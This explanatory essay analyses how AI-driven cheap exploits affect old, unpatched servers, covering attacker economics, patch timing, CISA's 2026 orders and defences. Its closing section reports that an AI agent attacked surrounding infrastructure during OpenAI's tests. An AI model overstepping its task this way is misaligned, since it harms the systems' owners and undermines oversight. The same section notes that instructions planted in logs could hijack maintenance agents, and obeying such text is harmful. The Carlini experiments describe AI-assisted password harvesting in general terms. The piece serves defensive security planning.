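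One pair of flaws is weak evidence, and the data are from 2013 or earlier. Most of the attacks were probably on personal computers, and the results for server software were mixed. A shortage of people able to write exploits could also produce the same pattern, even if attackers were willing to do the work. But AI would ease that shortage too, so the practical conclusion is similar.

Allodi and colleagues suggest that owners might do better to block the one exploit in use than to install every update, since updates can break things. This advice assumes that a blocked attacker is unlikely to switch to another exploit. If a second exploit costs a few hundred dollars, the attacker can afford to try another flaw.

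The theory also suggests that AI-written exploits add little risk for old servers that attackers can already get into, because an attacker with a reliable exploit doesn't need a new one.

### Is profit the real limit?

Cheaper exploits may not matter much if criminals' main obstacle is making money from attacks. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) tried to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year even though many are careless about security. They argued that someone who attacks people in large numbers has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

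Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a criminal has to choose a target, break in and turn the access into money, and that the last step is much harder than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, for example, so thieves need accomplices to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice, so the supply of recruits limits the number of thefts, and extra stolen passwords are worth very little.

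Hijacked home computers were also cheap. Herley cites 2011 research reporting that criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each.

The model's result is very different at these prices. If each hijacked server earns 15 cents and the attack works 30% of the time, the attacker earns an average of 4.5 cents per attempt. If an attempt still costs $1, the attack loses money however many servers there are, even with a free exploit. If an attempt costs one cent, the average profit is 3.5 cents, and an attacker with a $500 exploit must attack 14,286 servers to break even, so rare software would still be fairly safe.

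Some machines are worth far more than the average, but an attacker has to find them. Suppose one in 10,000 is worth a careful attack, and the attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 pays off. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the valuable machines as among the rest, and few signs are that reliable.

Attackers can also get in without exploiting a flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) disputes the idea that attacks increase in proportion as flaws become cheaper to find. It quotes figures from the telecoms company Verizon, in which attackers exploited flaws in 20% of breaches, misused login details in 22% and used phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%. If a stolen password costs less than $500, a fall in the cost of an exploit from $20,000 to $500 makes no difference to an attack that uses the password.

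### Earning more from each server

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) reply to this objection in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They agree that attackers need to make a profit, and they use nearly the same model, but they argue that language models can increase *v* as well as reduce *F*.

Criminals have had to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and studying a few closely. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an earlier paper by Herley, similarly distinguishes between attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach and attacks that take effort for each victim. The second type is profitable only if the victims are worth more than average. A language model can study each victim for the price of the computing, so criminals could also tailor an attack on thousands of people to each of them.

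An attacker who takes over a web server often just copies its database, in which the passwords are usually scrambled. A programmer could instead alter the login page to record each password as the user types it, but every application handles logins differently, so doing this on thousands of servers would take too long. To test whether an AI model could do this work, Carlini and colleagues set up five web applications in four programming languages and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet control of each server. The model made the change correctly in all five and got four of them running again with the change in place.

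In another experiment, a language model searched half a million emails from Enron, the US energy company. It found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool, and made far fewer mistakes. The search cost roughly $60 to $100 with the model and $1.50 with the conventional tool. The researchers calculated that the extra expense would pay off if a password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing the false ones cost nothing.

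Their test on rare software was less successful. They had the model read the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported possible flaws in 54 of them, and 19 of these reports were correct. Three of the flaws were serious. The search cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw. The model could not yet write and check the exploits itself, and the researchers concluded that such attacks were probably not profitable at the time. Only one of the developers they contacted replied.

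These experiments are good evidence that models can do the work, but weak evidence about profit because nobody sold anything. Using a model to find twice as many bank passwords does not give thieves twice as many accomplices to move the money. If they already have more passwords than they can use, extra ones are worth almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues' threshold of 40 cents holds only if there is a buyer.

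On the other hand, the price of a home computer in 2011 is a poor guide to the value of a company's server, which may hold customer records or passwords for more important machines. Ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays, also removes the need for a buyer, and it works on almost any machine with data that the owner needs. Models have also become much better at writing exploits since early 2025, so the browser-extension result is an outdated estimate of cost.

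The real-world evidence partly supports each side. Attackers never took over 11 of Karl and colleagues' 18 unprotected applications, so something other than the cost of an exploit must have kept them away. But the internet provider that Microsoft described was breached through a custom application, which presumably ran nowhere else. With *N* equal to one, that attack made sense only if the victim was valuable or the attack was very cheap.

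Attackers' need to make a profit probably still protects a server that has nothing valuable on it and no connection to anything valuable. It gives much less protection to a company that runs rare software on a server full of customer data. That server was always worth breaking into, and the main obstacle was the cost of preparing an exploit for so few targets, which is the cost AI reduces most.

Neither side's argument covers attackers who are not after money. Government spies may spend $20,000 on an exploit for one server and never earn any of it back. Cheaper exploits let them attack more targets with the same budget.

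### How long to wait before patching

Installing a patch can also do damage. It may crash the server, break an application that depends on the old behaviour or fail to fix the flaw. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, therefore treated a delay as a choice that could be sensible. They advised installing a patch as soon as

(chance that the patch is faulty × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in

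The risk that a patch will break something falls with time because other people install it and report problems. The risk of being attacked through the unpatched flaw rises at first as more attackers learn to exploit it.

The researchers examined 112 patches for security flaws from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them (18%) because they were faulty. Half of these faults were found within 17.5 days of the patch's release, but one took 500 days. The researchers suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days before patching, because fewer new faults were found after those points. They acknowledged that this works only if other people install the patches first.

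A rough calculation shows how AI could change that advice. Suppose that recovering from a faulty patch costs $2,000. At the 2002 rate, installing a patch on the first day has an expected cost of about $360. After 18 days, half of the faulty patches have been identified, so waiting until then lowers the expected cost to about $200 and saves about $160.

The owner has to compare that saving with the added risk of a break-in. If a break-in would do $100,000 of damage, a yearly risk of 2% means an expected loss of about $100 over the 18-day wait, so waiting is better. At a yearly risk of 10%, the expected loss is about $490, so patching at once is better. The rise from 2% to 10% that made upgrading worthwhile also makes it too expensive to wait for others to test the patch.

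This calculation assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the year and that a single flaw accounts for all of it. Attacks often begin soon after a patch comes out, which is another reason to patch quickly. Patches may also be more reliable now than they were in 2001, though faulty ones still appear. The argument for waiting hardly applies to a server that is years behind, because other people tested most of the missing patches long ago. But a jump across many releases is more likely to break something than a single patch.

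Owners who can't install every patch also have to choose what to patch first. A common approach is to start with flaws that attackers are known to use. Jiang and colleagues compared this with starting with the flaws expected to do the most harm. They used a simulated game in which the attacker knew the defenders' rule and chose which exploits to build. Starting with flaws already under attack worked better when exploits were expensive, but going by expected harm worked better when they were cheap, provided the harm scores were accurate. A defender who waits for evidence of attacks leaves other flaws open for longer, and cheap exploits make those flaws worth attacking.

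The game's costs are invented and each round had only eight flaws, so the game can't show whether real exploits are already cheap enough to reverse the advice. It does show why past attacks can be a misleading guide. Those attacks happened when exploits were more expensive, and attackers may respond if enough defenders change what they patch.

In June 2026, CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to put off lower-risk ones. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw if it is exposed to the internet, attackers are already using it and can automate the attack, and a successful attack gives them full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). These criteria fit the model fairly well because exposure lets attackers reach the server, automation lowers the cost of each attempt, and full control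 makes a success worth more. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the order to AI's effect on the number of flaws found and the time left to fix them.

AI can speed up defence as well as attack, and *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical study of how flaws and attackers multiply, models both effects. In its model, security depends on how quickly defenders find and patch flaws compared with how quickly attacks grow. Whichever is slower, finding or patching, limits the defence, so speeding up only the other may achieve little. If nobody patches a server, its owner gets no benefit from AI that finds flaws or writes fixes.

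### Damage to other people

The owner's calculation leaves out the harm to people who have no say in the decision. Attackers can use a hijacked server to send spam, spread malware or attack other machines while hiding their location. If the server holds other people's data, those people suffer too, as Equifax's customers did.

Suppose that a break-in costs the owner $100,000 and everyone else $250,000. At a yearly risk of 2%, the owner expects to lose $2,000 and has no financial reason to spend $6,000 on upgrades. But the total expected loss is $7,000, so the upgrade would be worthwhile for society. If AI raises the risk to 10%, the owner expects to lose $10,000 and has enough financial reason to upgrade. AI could therefore lead some owners to make upgrades that were already worthwhile for society, if they notice that the risk has risen.

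Cheaper exploitation will not make patching worthwhile for an owner who hardly values the server. If a break-in would cost the owner only $5,000, spending $6,000 a year to prevent it would not be justified even if one were certain to happen every year. Attackers can still use such a server as a base for other attacks. As servers become cheaper to take over, more of these machines become worth hijacking, and most of the damage falls on other people.

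Cheaper exploits also reduce the protection that owners get from each other's patching. Each patched server lowers *N*, the number of servers the attacker can hit. Suppose that 1,500 servers run the same program and the exploit costs $20,000. If 72 owners patch, the attacker can't profit from the remaining 1,428 servers, so their owners are safe without patching. If the exploit costs $500, 1,465 owners have to patch before the last 35 are safe.

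## What can the owner of an old server do about it?

An owner can make an old server safer without fixing any of its flaws, by switching it off or letting fewer people connect to it. These measures matter most for end-of-support software, because its maker no longer supplies fixes. They also work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

| Measure | Flaws with a public exploit | Known flaws without one | Undiscovered flaws |
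|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the server | Removes them | Removes them | Removes them |
| Take it off the public internet | Outsiders can't reach them | Outsiders can't reach them | Outsiders can't reach them |
| Upgrade or patch | Fixes those that have a patch | Fixes those that have a patch | Little effect until someone finds the flaw and the maker fixes it |
| Isolate it from other machines | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
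| Filter requests | Blocks many attacks | Helps if someone can work out a rule | Helps only if the attack resembles a known one |
| Monitor it | May reveal a break-in | May reveal a break-in | May reveal a break-in |

### Why old servers stay online

The server often runs an application that works only with old software. This may be why Arakas and colleagues found unsupported versions on 61% of machines running PHP but on only 5% of those running the Apache HTTP Server. A new version of a programming language can break programs written for the old one, whereas a new version of a web server can usually deliver the same pages as before.

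Medical and industrial equipment, such as a hospital scanner or a factory controller, can outlast its software by many years. If the manufacturer had the equipment certified as a complete system, the owner may need the manufacturer's approval or new safety tests before changing anything.

Some old servers stay online because the person who understood them has left and nobody dares to touch them. Others, such as a test machine or the server for a campaign website that ended years ago, stay online only because everyone has forgotten them. Forgotten servers are the easiest to deal with once someone finds them, because the owner can switch them off. A server that is still needed may have to stay in use, so its owner has to protect it in some other way.

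### Finding out what is exposed

Every other measure depends on an inventory, although an inventory fixes nothing by itself. The owner can compare records of which servers should exist with an outside scan of which ones respond. Machines that appear in the scan but not in the records deserve attention first. Scanning is cheap, and Shadowserver already warns network owners about vulnerable machines it finds.

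The search can still miss things. A department may have rented a server that the head office doesn't know about, and a scan covers only the addresses someone gives it. Equifax scanned its own network a week after the Struts disclosure and missed the flaw. An inventory also goes out of date as soon as someone sets up another machine.

US federal agencies must now identify every machine that outsiders can reach and update their lists of exposed addresses every quarter. Automox, which sells patching software, says that CISA treats an agency's machine as exposed unless the agency can prove otherwise. That seems sensible, because a machine nobody can account for is probably unmaintained.

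### Retiring the server

The main difficulty in retiring a server is replacing whatever people still use it for. If an old website only displays information, the owner can save its pages as plain files and put them on a maintained server, which leaves no old application to attack. If nobody knows whether a server still does anything, the owner can block connections to it for a few weeks and see whether anyone reports a problem. That may not catch a job that runs once a year, so an offline copy is worth keeping.

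Switching the server off does not undo an earlier break-in. An attacker may already have copied passwords from it, and these may still work on other machines, so the owner should change them.

### Taking it off the public internet

Many old servers that have to keep running don't need to accept connections from everyone. The owner can put them behind a virtual private network (VPN), which people must log in to first, or accept connections only from a few known addresses. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, calls reducing exposure one of the most effective ways to cut the number of exploits aimed at an organisation. It stresses this for legacy systems, administrators' login pages and industrial equipment.

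This helps against all three classes of flaw because an outsider's exploit has to reach the server to work, whether it is ten years old or uses a flaw that an agent discovered this morning. The server also no longer counts toward *N*, the number of targets an attacker can use to recover the cost of an exploit.

The main drawback is inconvenience, since every user needs an account and some way to connect. This approach does not work for an online shop, because the owner does not know the customers in advance.

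The VPN gateway is also an internet-facing machine, and attackers often target such machines, including BeyondTrust's and Fortinet's remote-access products. Someone therefore has to keep the gateway patched, but that is much less work than patching twenty old servers behind it. An attacker who steals an employee's login or takes over another machine on the network may still be able to reach the old server.

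### Upgrading or patching

If the server has to stay public, the owner should bring its software up to date, even though updates can introduce new flaws. An owner who moved from Apache 2.4.54 to 2.4.70 with HTTP/2 switched on would have gained the critical flaw that Apache fixed in November 2026, and would have had to upgrade again. The first upgrade would still have been worth making because it removed more than three years' worth of older flaws.

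The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises owners of unsupported software to "replace technologies, or bring them back within support", especially where outsiders can reach them, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Some makers sell extended updates for old products, but many of the Microsoft IIS servers that Shadowserver counted were too old to receive them.

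A joint fact sheet from CISA, the FBI and the UK's NCSC recommends that owners who can't immediately replace an unsupported device install the last version its maker supported. For a server on Apache's 2.2 series, that would be 2.2.34. Installing it would close many of the flaws found up to 2017, including some that probably have public exploits, but none found later.

When an upgrade fails, it's usually because it broke the application, so owners should test upgrades on a copy of the server first. Patching doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so the owner of a server that has been exposed for years should look for signs of a break-in, or rebuild the machine from clean software instead of upgrading it in place.

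### Isolating, filtering and monitoring

Sometimes an owner can neither hide a server nor upgrade it, which leaves compensating controls.

A filter inspects each request and rejects those that match its rules. If a flaw has a public exploit, a security company can study the exploit and write a rule that recognises it. For a known flaw without an exploit, the company has to work out from the advisory or patch which requests would be dangerous. For an undiscovered flaw, it has no information on which to base a rule.

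Even a rule for a known flaw can be too narrow. Apache's first fix for the 2021 flaw missed a second spelling of the path, and a filter that recognised only the first reported spelling would have missed it too. Agents can try many variations, but the agents that Liu and colleagues tested in 2025 never got past an up-to-date filter.

Broader rules can stop some attacks on flaws that nobody has reported. For example, a rule that rejects any request for a file outside the shared folder may block a path traversal attack. But some attacks look like normal use. The zero-day that criminals were preparing in May 2026 relied on a mistaken exception in a login check, so a filter might not have blocked the request. Filters also block some legitimate requests, and an owner who gets complaints may switch off a rule that protects the server.

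Isolation limits what attackers can do after they get in. An isolated server has no route to other databases and holds no passwords that work elsewhere, unlike the first system that attackers entered at Equifax. Most of the work is finding out which connections an old application needs. Isolation often fails because someone opens a connection for a temporary job and never closes it.

Monitoring can reveal an attack through any kind of flaw, since copying a customer database looks much the same no matter how the attacker got in, but someone has to respond in time. At the internet provider that Microsoft described, the attackers had reached three more servers within 13 minutes, so reading an alert the next morning would have been too late.

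In August 2026, CISA published lessons from two exercises in which its own staff acted as attackers. According to TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the “Patch Apocalypse”*, one organisation's security team caught the intrusion early and contained it. The other organisation also had security controls, but its detection was poorly tuned and its processes were disconnected, so the attackers could move much more freely.

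Action1, another seller of patching software, quotes CISA's general security goals, under which a sufficient compensating control must make the machine unreachable from the public internet or make its flaws harder to exploit. The goals list monitoring as an example, but monitoring alone does neither.

### What CISA ordered in 2026

CISA turned some of this advice into orders in 2026. The orders bind only US federal civilian agencies, though CISA encourages everyone else to follow them.

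The February order, BOD 26-02, covers end-of-support edge devices. CISA's fact sheet *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) describes edge devices as technology on a network's boundary that outsiders can reach, such as firewalls, routers, VPN gateways and load balancers (which distribute traffic among servers). The order therefore probably doesn't cover most old web servers, though it does cover many of the devices that protect them.

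Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the first three steps, and Nucleus Security, which sells software for managing flaws, gives the dates of the last two:

- **Immediately:** Update any edge device that can still take an update, unless this would break something essential.
- **Within three months:** List the agency's devices that appear on CISA's own list of unsupported products.
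- **Within one year:** Remove and replace devices whose support had already ended.
- **By 5 August 2027:** Replace the remaining unsupported devices.
- **By 5 February 2028:** Have a permanent process for finding such devices and tracking when their support ends.

Other owners can't simply copy the second step, because CISA has not published its list, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

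The June order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), sets deadlines for fixing flaws in any system that a civilian agency uses or that someone else runs for it. It exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. It binds contractors only if their contracts require compliance, but according to Inside Privacy, agencies must review those contracts to see whether they need changes.

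Each deadline depends on four questions. Can outsiders reach the machine? Is the flaw on CISA's KEV list? Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from finding targets to exploiting them? Does success give them total control, or only partial? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations:

| On CISA's KEV list? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
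|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
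| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

The agency must also meet the three-day deadline for a flaw that nobody has seen exploited if it is on an exposed machine, gives attackers total control and can be exploited automatically. This resembles the approach favoured in Jiang and colleagues' simulated game when exploits took few resources to make, which was to rank flaws by expected harm instead of waiting for attacks.

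Taking the machine off the internet extends that deadline from three days to 60, and also extends five of the other seven deadlines. It doesn't change the deadline for the most serious case, perhaps because attackers may already be inside the network.

AI could shorten some deadlines without any change to the rules. CERT/CC's definition of an automatable attack includes preparing the exploit, which AI agents increasingly do. If a flaw that once took an expert to exploit becomes automatable, an agency may have three days instead of 14 to fix it on an exposed machine.

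Agencies also need answers to the four questions for each flaw. CISA says it publishes answers to three of them for every CVE, but Garrity says in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's ratings cover only 45.8% of CVEs. His employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings that cover 90%.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines, so it is too early to know how many will succeed. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, makes matching rules mandatory by the same date.

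Advice in other countries is similar but mostly voluntary. Ollie Whitehouse, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in May 2026 of a coming "patch wave" as AI exposes old weaknesses. Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming* quotes the NCSC's advice to keep as few systems as possible on the internet and to patch from the edge of the network inwards. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* tells companies to fix all critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems. This rule is simpler than CISA's, but it could leave low-scoring flaws unpatched that an attacker can chain together.

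### How fast organisations patch

Few organisations patch within three days. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report analysed patching at more than 13,000 organisations. They took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw on CISA's KEV list, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. They fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%.

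The 11-day rise may be too large, because the two medians may not cover the same flaws. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a median of 32 days for edge devices from the 2025 edition. GreyNoise cites a separate median of 38 days from that edition for all flaws on the list, which would make the rise only five days. GreyNoise also gives 38 as the percentage of flaws fixed, which CyberScoop confirms, so the 38 days could be a mistake. The fall in the share of flaws fixed is therefore better evidence that patching got worse.

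If organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, the median of 43 days presumably leaves out the ones they never finished fixing.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a much shorter median of nine days, using data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. This figure seems to count each affected machine separately. Suppose a company has a flaw on 100 machines and fixes 60 within nine days but the last one only after 43. The median would be nine days or less, even though attackers could use the flaw to get into the company for 43 days. The last machine fixed may well be an old server that nobody wants to change.

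Even on Qualys's measure, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% the year before. About 9% had no prospect of a fix soon. Security Point Break (2026) reports that 60–70% were still open after seven days. These figures can be compared only roughly with the three-day deadline, because they include machines that outsiders can't reach, which often have longer deadlines under CISA's order.

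Organisations slowed down even though they were doing more. Qualys counted 527 million cases of a listed flaw on a machine in 2025, 78% more than in 2024. Owners fixed 63.7 million of them before CISA listed the flaw, which was 30% more than the year before but a smaller share of the total. Abbasi concludes that processes which depend on people have reached a limit and that automation is the answer. Qualys sells such automation, but the workload did grow, and by enough to explain much of the delay.

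Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data stop in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery. The number of flaws published each month doubled between January and August 2026, so the delays may be longer now. The figures also cover only machines that someone was scanning, so they leave out forgotten servers.

### Using AI to defend old servers

Defenders can use the same kinds of agent as attackers, with the advantage that they can give the agent the server's settings and source code, let it log in, and have it practise on an exact copy.

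Agents can help find neglected machines, as ARTEMIS did with the old management controller in Lin and colleagues' test. A person still has to check the results, because agents also report successes that did not happen.

An agent can also test whether a newly published flaw affects an unsupported release, a check the maker may no longer do. CVE-Genie cost a few dollars per flaw, so an owner could afford to test hundreds. If the agent exploits the flaw on a copy of the server, the owner knows that the flaw is dangerous. A failure is weak evidence of safety, because CVE-Genie failed on about half of the flaws it tried.

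If the old release has the flaw and its source code is available, a model can try to adapt the fix from a newer version. One way to test the result is to rerun the original exploit and see whether it fails, but Apache's incomplete fix in version 2.4.50 would have passed that test. A stricter test would have a second agent look for ways around the fix, and would also check that the application still works.

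Writing the patch may not be the slowest step, though. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers still have no patch. Someone has to review and release each patch, and then someone has to install it on the old server.

Moving old applications to supported platforms would help more, because it would remove one of the main reasons for keeping old servers. An experiment on attacks by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues gives some idea of the difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet altered the login pages of five web applications but could get only four of them running again. One failure in five is acceptable to an attacker, but not to an owner whose payroll runs on the failed application.

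Models have improved greatly since that test in early 2025, but moving a whole application is still a much larger job than changing a login page. Old applications often have no written description of what they should do, so the owner may discover months later that the new version rounds invoices differently, for example. AI also can't remove the need for a manufacturer's approval or a safety test on certified equipment.

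### Giving an agent the keys

An agent that can update every server has the access an intruder wants. It also has to read outside material, such as logs of visitors' requests, where an attacker could plant instructions for it.

Some agents also go beyond their task without any attacker's help. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding infrastructure. This happened during very hard hacking tasks with the safeguards off, so it is a poor guide to how often an agent would do the same during routine maintenance. It is still a good reason to limit an agent's access.

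NCSC New Zealand advises organisations that use AI to look for flaws to run it in an isolated environment, preferably a test one, with only the permissions it needs. It also warns that a hosted AI service may send source code to the vendor. The UK's NCSC raises similar concerns and wants people as well as AI to check the findings, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

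The case for such limits is stronger when an agent makes changes as well as looking for flaws. A cautious owner can let the agent prepare and test an upgrade on a copy of the server that contains no real customer data. A person then approves the result, and an ordinary program installs it. This is slower than full automation, but a bad upgrade is less likely to reach the live server.

### Owners who do not patch today

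AI is most likely to help owners who know about their old servers and want to fix them but can't afford the work. A company with a hundred outdated applications may now be able to migrate many that used to cost too much to rewrite. Cheaper upgrades won't help with forgotten servers, because their owners won't ask an agent to upgrade them.

Automatic updates help some of these owners because they install patches without any further decision from the owner, and the UK's NCSC recommends them where possible. However, the owner has to switch them on before losing interest, and they stop helping when support for the software ends.

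Hosting companies know which customers rent which machines, so they could do more to scan for old software, warn the owners and offer an upgrade that an agent has already tested. But many warnings go unanswered, as Alderson found with an abandoned application and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found with browser extensions.

If a customer doesn't respond, the hosting company could block public access to the server without changing anything on it. That would protect against all three classes of flaw, but it might also cut off a clinic's booking system. The hosting company would risk losing the customer, while much of the benefit would go to other people.
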